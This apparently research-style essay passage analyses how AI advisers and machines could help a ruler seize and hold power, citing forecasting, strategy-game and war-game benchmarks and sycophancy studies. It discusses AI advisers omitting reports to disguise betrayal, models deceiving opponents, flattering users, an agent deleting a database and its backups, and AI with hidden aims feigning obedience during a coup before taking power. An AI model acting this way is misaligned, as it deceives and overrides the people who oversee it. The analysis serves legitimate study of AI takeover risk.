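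An adviser can also disguise betrayal more easily than a general, who has to move troops to change sides. The adviser only has to leave out a few reports, and if the attempt fails, the omission looks like an honest mistake.

However, a disloyal adviser may still help the attempt succeed. If its aims are easier to reach once the ruler controls the state, it has good reason to give excellent advice until then.

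### What forecasting contests measure

A ruler will want to know whether an attempt is likely to succeed, and AI has recently become very good at prediction. In the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, a bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A year later, AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) withdrew an earlier judgment that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company, but other evidence supports the revised view.

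*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points that summer, a gap small enough to be chance. Individually, four of the professionals still beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion on its own benchmark in July.

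These contests measure how well forecasters assign probabilities to events when other people write the questions and much of the relevant information is public. The spring Metaculus contest, for example, included questions on how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Forecasting Tesla's deliveries doesn't change them, but a plotter has to predict how officers will react to the plot itself, using rumors that some of those officers may have planted.

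A secret plot also has no market price or other public estimate for an AI adviser to start from. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI that is good at improving on public estimates, or at least at not making them worse, may be much weaker without them. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian translation of an article from *The Economist*, asks whether some things are beyond prediction by both people and AI. A coup may be one of them, because it depends on what thousands of officers will think about one another on a single night.

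Still, political forecasting is similar enough to the ruler's problem that these results are relevant to both the usefulness and the danger of an AI adviser. An AI that forecasts as well as the best human forecasters is useful to a ruler, but it is also the well-informed vizier that Egorov and Sonin warn about.

### Has planning lagged behind mathematics?

Davidson told AXRP in August 2025 that AI would probably become good at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so models get clear feedback in training. The results of a political plan depend on a complicated society, and even afterward it may be hard to tell whether the plan was good. Davidson thought developers might eventually get around this by having models learn from history and practice in simple artificial worlds.

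Events since then have largely fit this prediction. By August 2026, as de Neufville notes, AI could solve important open problems in mathematics. The progress in forecasting also fits Davidson's reasoning, because every contest question eventually gets an answer that can be scored. Long strategy games, which are closer to planning, have been much harder for AI.

In *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), AI agents played *Civilization VI*, a game in which players build rival empires over 300 turns or more. The agents won only 3 of 23 games against the game's built-in opponents. They were instructed to check every 20 turns how close anyone was to winning, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of 20 defeats they could have seen coming, they didn't check at all during the last 20 turns. They also wrote plans for the next few turns but often failed to carry them out, and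 scored between 48% and 66% for following through, depending on the model.

Andrews and colleagues call this a pilot study. Dropping a plan can be sensible when circumstances change, and they did not test a simple program on the same interface for comparison. But a ruler would worry about an adviser that forgets to watch its rivals even after being told to.

Strategy games also show why planning is hard to train. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) compared pairs of positions in eight games and found that the position with the better current score led to the worse outcome in 8–68% of pairs, depending on the game. In those cases, a model that learns to raise its score each turn will learn to prefer the worse position. Political moves often bring similar short-term gains that do harm later, as when a plotter wins over one ambitious general and alarms three others.

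This weakness may not last. In *SAGA*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built agents that carry lessons from one *Civilization*-style game to the next, and on four maps the agents' fifth game was consistently better than their first. But the agents improved by playing repeatedly, and a usurper can't start over in the same country.

### War games and deadlines

War games resemble a political crisis more closely. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one.

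The models often assessed their opponents accurately and used those assessments to deceive them. But deadlines changed the results a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with a deadline. In one game, Claude was far ahead with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness, but GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. There were few games, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenarios.

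An adviser's record during years of quiet preparation may therefore be weak evidence of how reliable its advice will be on the night of a coup. Yoon's forces in Seoul had about two and a half hours to stop legislators from voting, and an adviser that had correctly predicted those legislators' behavior for months could have misjudged them in those hours.

Payne also found that no model made a concession at any point in the tournament, although eight kinds were available, from a minimal gesture to complete surrender. When they were losing, the models either reduced the violence or escalated. A plotter whose attempt is collapsing may badly need advice to give something up.

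*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for recommendations in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, repeating every version of each question five times. In scenarios about escalating a conflict, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of questions. The advice also depended on which country the model was advising, and seven of the eight models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons most often when advising North Korea.

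The benchmark has no correct answers, so it measures how consistent the advice is, not how good it is. Payne's games have winners, but the opponents are other models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons with human decisions in realistic geopolitical simulations are still scarce. About half of coups fail, and nobody has shown that AI strategists are worse than the generals and politicians who usually plan them.

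### Advice that the ruler wants to hear

Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, a habit called sycophancy. Officials have often done the same to rulers by sending them false good news. Research reviewed in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than people would, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

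A small amount of flattery could be enough to cause a disaster. If a coup has a 60% chance of success and the ruler needs a 75% chance to break even, the ruler should not attempt it. An adviser that raises its estimate to 80% to match the ruler's hopes would lead the ruler to attempt it anyway.

A ruler who argues well for a mistaken view may get especially bad advice from an AI. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability problems along with a wrong answer that the user supposedly favored. When the user also gave reasons for the wrong answer, the models' performance fell by 34% on average, compared with 11% and 7% when the answer was suggested in two other ways. Some of the best-performing models were among the most easily misled.

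But sycophantic advice can be useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people tasks such as dividing up an investment or predicting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who talked to it ended up further from their initial leanings, on average, than people who decided alone. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected the opposite result.

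In a study by Conlon and Schwardmann, talking to a chatbot moderated people's leanings, probably because it also told them things they hadn't thought of. It made them somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the moderating effect disappeared, but the chatbot still didn't push people measurably further toward their leanings than having no conversation.

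This is good evidence that flattery doesn't necessarily ruin advice, at least for ordinary people making small decisions. But participants couldn't punish the chatbot or change how it worked. A ruler who controls an AI adviser's training can reward it for agreeing, perhaps without noticing, and may end up with an adviser much more sycophantic than the models on the market.

Training a model to defer less to its user may also make it less responsive to real information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that this deference is part of a general tendency to revise answers in light of whatever the model has just read. Suppose a ruler tells an AI adviser that the head of the air force has promised to help. The adviser should change its plan if this is true but not if it is wishful thinking, and it may have only the ruler's word to go on.

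### Second opinions

A ruler who distrusts one adviser can consult several, ask them for facts that someone can check, and make the final decision alone. If each adviser recognizes a good occasion 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time. A majority of nine would exceed the 97% that made advice worth following in the example above.

Real models' errors are not that independent. If they were as correlated as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found for forecasts by leading companies' models, nine advisers would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Wilson's results also suggest that adding more models doesn't help by itself. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question, a far larger gap than for the team of the ten best bots.

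How much a second model adds depends on the question. When Jensen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs, 27 of the 28 pairs gave measurably different patterns of advice on escalation, but none did on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons. So a ruler who consulted all eight might get a real range of opinion on one decision and much the same opinion from every model on the next, without knowing which was which. All three of Payne's models refused to concede, and asking a fourth might not have helped.

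Different models may also be similarly sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their study to 54 other models from eight companies and found that their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model. A ruler who tells every model about the same hopes may therefore hear all of them repeat those hopes. Because models often answer the same question differently on another try, a ruler can also keep asking until one of them agrees.

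Consulting rival companies' models protects better against disloyalty, but it reveals the plot to more systems that may refuse to help and gives more companies a chance to notice it.

Checking facts helps only if the ruler chooses which facts to check. In the example of the 200 intelligence reports, a ruler who verified the adviser's 20 quotations would find nothing wrong, but one who read 20 reports chosen at random would almost certainly see the problem, because the chance that so few of them would describe loyal officers is less than one in a thousand. Random sampling works only if the reports are also stored somewhere the adviser doesn't control, which may not be the case if the same AI collects and summarizes the intelligence.

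If the ruler makes the final decision, the AI can't launch an attempt to seize power by itself. This protects the ruler much less against bad advice, because the ruler still chooses among options the AI has described.

### When the strategy is obvious

Davidson argued that a president hardly needs a strategist if the military's robots already follow the president's orders. Such a president could get by with ordinary advice and ignore most of it.

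Davidson was much less sure that exclusive access to excellent advice would be enough to stage a coup. Plotters would most naturally use that advice to work out how to get loyal AI into the armed forces. So the plotters who depend most on an AI adviser don't yet command the force they need, and they have to rely on its judgment through a long campaign in which opponents respond to every move.

Even a president with a robot army would find it hard to know whether the robots are loyal. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a head of state could use AI to assess which AI systems would help with a coup. If the adviser and the robots run on the same model, the ruler is relying on that model's assessment of its own loyalty.

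## Seizing power and holding it as different tests of obedience

AI that is reliable enough to win a coup may be too unreliable to govern with. A military coup can be over in a day, and Powell and Thyne's list counts one as successful once the plotters have held power for a week. The new ruler then has to depend on the AI for years, through wars, recessions and arguments over who rules next.

During a coup, other people's hesitation helps the plotters, because officers who wait to see who will win leave the government undefended. Once the plotters are in office, hesitation hurts them, for example because tax collectors who wait to see what happens bring in no revenue. Similarly, an army of government robots that halts when it gets conflicting orders helps the plotters during the coup, but once they rule, it also halts whenever someone disputes their orders.

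Opponents can also adapt over five years, which they can hardly do in one night. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, described surveillance to Truex as a cat-and-mouse game in which people work out what the government is watching for and do something else.

A coup also doesn't test whether obedience will outlast the ruler. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, recounts how Syria's president, Hafez al-Asad, lost his chosen heir in a car crash in 1994 and recalled another son, Bashar, who was training as an eye doctor in London. Hafez spent his last years eliminating people who might challenge Bashar, presumably because officers who obeyed the father would not automatically obey the son. A ruler's AI would also need instructions for the ruler's death. An AI that obeys one named person would have no one to obey after that person died, while an AI that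 obeys whoever holds the office would also obey anyone who seized the office.

The two tests differ less in an executive coup. A head of government who removes the checks on the office over several years can use AI throughout, while human officials can still catch its mistakes. By the time nobody can remove the leader, the AI may already have been used during an election and a recession.

### How small yearly risks add up

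Call a betrayal fatal if it ends the ruler's hold on power. If the chance of one is *r* in every year, whatever happened in earlier years, the chance of lasting *n* years without one is

(1 − *r*)*ⁿ*.

With a 2% yearly risk, the chance of lasting 30 years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

| Yearly risk of fatal betrayal | Chance of lasting 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 95% | 86% |
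| 2% | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

A plotter might reasonably accept a 10% chance that the AI betrays them during a coup. The same risk every year would make a long reign very unlikely. To have a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, a ruler would need a yearly risk of about 0.35%. Nobody could confirm a risk that low by watching the AI behave well, since even after ten years without a betrayal, the yearly risk could plausibly be as high as 26%.

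The ruler also won't have the same AI for 30 years. Keeping an old model would expose the regime to rivals with better ones, but each new model could have a hidden flaw. Suppose the ruler replaces the AI every two years, and each of the 15 models has an independent 2% chance of a fatal hidden aim. The chance that all 15 are safe is 74%.

These chances might not be independent if each model helps to build the next. Davidson and colleagues describe a company head who has AI secretly make the next generation of models loyal to the company head, and that generation then does the same to the one after. A ruler could use the same method to keep the AI loyal through many replacements. But an AI with hidden aims of its own could also pass those aims down, and all later models would then share them.

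The regime's censorship can make new models worse. Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication in China, told Truex about asking DeepSeek's chatbot for help with a family trip to the Great Wall. When the answer mentioned something related to Mao Zedong, the chatbot deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket information. Roberts added that the posts officials write to distract the public will end up in later models' training data. A ruler who governs through AI for decades would have to keep correcting for these problems, which someone planning to seize power in one night can ignore.

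### How autocrats lose power

Svolik's data show who usually betrays dictators. They cover authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day and lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The cause of the leader's fall is clear in 303 cases.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
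| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik's insiders include members of the inner circle, the government and the security forces, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 counts as a coup. Insiders were also the most common cause of removal among leaders who had lasted at least a year.

The threat from insiders gives a ruler good reason to want AI. Suppose a ruler faces a 6% risk of forced removal each year, and insiders account for 68% of it. The ruler's chance of lasting 30 years is then 16%. If AI replaced every insider and never betrayed the ruler, the yearly risk would fall to 1.9% and the chance of lasting 30 years would rise to 56%. Even an AI with a 2% yearly chance of fatal betrayal would nearly double the ruler's original chance, to about 30%. In this example, replacing the insiders improves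 the ruler's chance as long as the AI's own risk is below about 4% a year, which is the risk the insiders posed.

The 6% is invented, though, and Svolik's percentages can't replace it, because they cover only leaders who fell and leave out those who died in office, lost an election or handed power to an heir. The categories also overlap. A popular uprising brought down Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989, but it succeeded because the army refused to keep using force after the protests spread. Obedient machines might have protected him from the uprising as well as from his colleagues.

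Insiders may also matter less than they used to. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that popular protest has become a more common way for autocrats to fall, while the share who fall to coups has dropped since the Cold War. Kling quotes a tally in *1984 finally has arrived* of the 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017. Protests brought down ten and elections 19, and many of those elections followed mass protests. But the tally counts regimes rather than leaders, so it misses cases like Khrushchev's, in which insiders replaced the leader and kept the regime.

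Qi (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, found that leaders who took power in a coup had significantly shorter tenures and a higher risk of removal than leaders who refused to leave office when their terms ended. Qi calls this kind of overstaying an "autocoup". The term is narrower than "executive coup" because it excludes leaders who expand their powers without overstaying. Autocoups also succeeded more often, in 87 of 110 attempts between 1945 and 2024 (79%), compared with about half of coups.

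Overstaying may not itself make rulers safer, since a leader who can ignore a term limit probably already had firm control of the state. Still, the comparison suggests that a general who takes the capital with robots will find power harder to hold than a president who uses AI to stay in office.

A ruler's risk can also fall over time. Svolik explains how a leader who begins as the first among equals can become nearly impossible for allies to remove. The allies' only real threat is to rebel, but a rebellion might fail, so they may let the leader take a little of their power. After several losses like this, they are too weak to rebel. Svolik expects this to be rare but to occur in every kind of dictatorship. Rulers who manage it usually lose power for reasons unrelated to their allies. A foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died of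 a stroke. AI could let a ruler reach the same position faster, by replacing the allies instead of outmaneuvering them for years.

### A few engineers in place of many officials

In *The AI Autocrat*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, Gunitsky and Schneier (2026) warn that automation would leave the ruler dependent on different people. In a summary of their argument, Gunitsky says that AI systems need a small staff to build, maintain and retrain them, and that the ruler can't evaluate such technical work. The engineers decide which threats the system flags and how it presents them. They can also adjust the software that selects what to censor and whom to arrest without anyone in the palace noticing. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard.

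The ruler doesn't know which engineers will turn out to be essential and can't train replacements quickly. Gunitsky thinks this is why Russia tried so hard to keep its tech workers in 2022, even fully exempting them from that autumn's mobilization for the war in Ukraine.

A small staff can be more dangerous than a large one if each member can do fatal damage alone. Suppose 12 engineers maintain the ruler's AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of betraying the ruler to a rival. If any one of them can bring the ruler down, the yearly risk is 11%, and the ruler's chance of lasting 30 years is only 3%. If it takes two engineers in the same year, the yearly risk falls to 0.6% and the chance of lasting 30 years rises to 83%.

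So a rule that two people must approve every change could solve much of the problem if engineers decide independently, as the calculation assumes. But 12 people who work in the same building can easily make a plan together. The second engineer also has to understand the change and be willing to object to it. A ruler who can't evaluate the work can't tell whether the second engineer really checked it.

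The engineers command no troops and have no popular following, so they would normally need a challenger to support. Gunitsky points out that the Praetorian Guard didn't have to kill Nero, because abandoning him for a rival was enough. A ruler who has removed every plausible rival is therefore safer from engineers who can only delay a warning, but not from engineers who can change which orders the robots obey, since those engineers could take power themselves.

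### Whether AI can replace the engineers

If AI can do the engineers' work too, the ruler no longer depends on them. Davidson and colleagues argue that a coup leader who started with human supporters could later replace everyone, even "their closest allies", with loyal AI. The superhuman AI in their scenario could also maintain and improve itself.

Gunitsky and Schneier assume that people will have to maintain AI for the foreseeable future, though Gunitsky acknowledges meeting a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that systems would soon be fully autonomous. The two accounts are compatible if they describe different periods, with a few engineers holding great power until AI can run without them.

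In late 2026, AI could do only part of this work. OpenAI's agents still failed most complex coding tasks involving inference, which a government that uses AI every day depends on heavily. Agents can also do serious damage during routine work. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a company's database and all its backups in April while trying to fix a problem.

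Besides software maintenance, data centers need electricity, cooling and new chips, and people still provide most of that. Many rulers would not employ these people themselves. According to Gunitsky, for example, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data center that is the United Arab Emirates' main AI project. A usurper in 2026 could perhaps manage with far fewer engineers than a large AI company employs, but would still need some.

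Better AI will weaken this objection, perhaps soon, but it won't give the ruler a way to check the AI's work. A ruler who can't tell whether an engineer has tampered with a system can't tell whether an AI has either. Once AI replaces the last engineer, the ruler's safety depends entirely on the AI's loyalty.

### AI that waits until the coup is over

An AI with hidden aims could behave perfectly throughout a coup and then take power for itself, so Davidson and colleagues think such a coup might succeed only temporarily.

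An AI with aims of its own has good reason to obey a plotter during a coup. The plotter wants to control the army and remove the courts, legislators and officials who might interfere. Those people could also stop the AI, so it gains from helping to remove them. It also gains whatever weapons and access the plotter gives it for the job. After the coup, the AI is stronger, and the ruler may be the only person left with the authority to shut it down. The AI then has much less to gain from obedience, so its obedience during the coup is poor evidence that it will keep obeying.

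Lukas Finnveden, one of Davidson's co-authors, has argued that a successful coup can still be good evidence that the AI is aligned. A coup leader has to trust the AI with enormous power and can't easily use people to control it, because most people oppose the coup. A misaligned AI would therefore have an excellent chance to keep the country for itself. If the AI instead hands power to the person who gave the orders, it is probably quite well aligned.

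How strong this evidence is depends on how likely a misaligned AI would be to hand over power anyway. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is aligned, judged before the coup, and *w* the chance that a misaligned AI would choose to wait. After the AI hands over power, the chance that it is aligned is

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*w*).

This assumes that an aligned AI would always hand over power. If *a* is 50%, the chance rises to 91% when a misaligned AI would wait 10% of the time, but only to 56% when it would wait 80% of the time.

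A critic of Finnveden's argument asked why an AI that had found people useful for taking over a country would stop finding them useful once it succeeded. The AI might keep a human leader in place because other governments would rather negotiate with a person. Finnveden replied that whether a human or an AI has taken over is then partly a question of definition. The leader in that case would have failed to hold power but wouldn't know it.

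An AI that depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs has a strong reason to wait, so a handover by such an AI is weak evidence of alignment. A handover by an AI that needed nobody would be much stronger evidence. The engineers whom Gunitsky and Schneier warn about may therefore protect the ruler, because an AI that turns on the ruler risks its own survival as long as the machines need people to maintain them. Replacing the last engineer removes a human threat to the ruler, but also one of the AI's best reasons to cooperate.

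### Early success and time to improve

A ruler may not need deeply reliable AI from the start, because one who gets through the early years can improve it. Suppose the yearly risk of fatal betrayal starts at 2% but halves every five years. The chance of lasting 30 years without a betrayal is then 86%, and it hardly falls after that. If the risk stays at 2%, the chance is 55% for 30 years and only 13% for a century. Davidson and colleagues warn that coup leaders could use AI to stay in power indefinitely, but this is realistic only if the risk keeps shrinking.

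Unlike a plotter, a ruler in office can test machines openly, order exercises with thousands of them, and replace a faulty model without arousing suspicion. This should reduce ordinary errors, but it would do much less against any hidden aims the machines have.

Some human rulers have lasted for decades with staff they couldn't trust. Mobutu Sese Seko seized power in Congo in 1965 and stayed until 1997, even though his unpaid soldiers rioted and looted the capital in 1991 and again in 1993. Gaddafi took Libya in a coup in 1969 and ruled for 42 years despite several plots by his own officers. Qi's findings suggest that most coup leaders do worse, but these exceptional cases show that a ruler can survive a great deal of disloyalty when the disloyal people want different things. Mobutu's soldiers cared more about being paid than about replacing him. Thousands of copies of one AI with the same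 hidden aim would not be divided this way.

Bashar al-Asad inherited the presidency of Syria in July 2000 and ruled for 24 years, more than 13 of them after the uprising of 2011. Many of his soldiers were poorly paid conscripts, and corruption was widespread, but with help from Russia and Iran they kept him in power through years of civil war. When rebels advanced in late November 2024, his army collapsed in less than two weeks, and he fled to Moscow.
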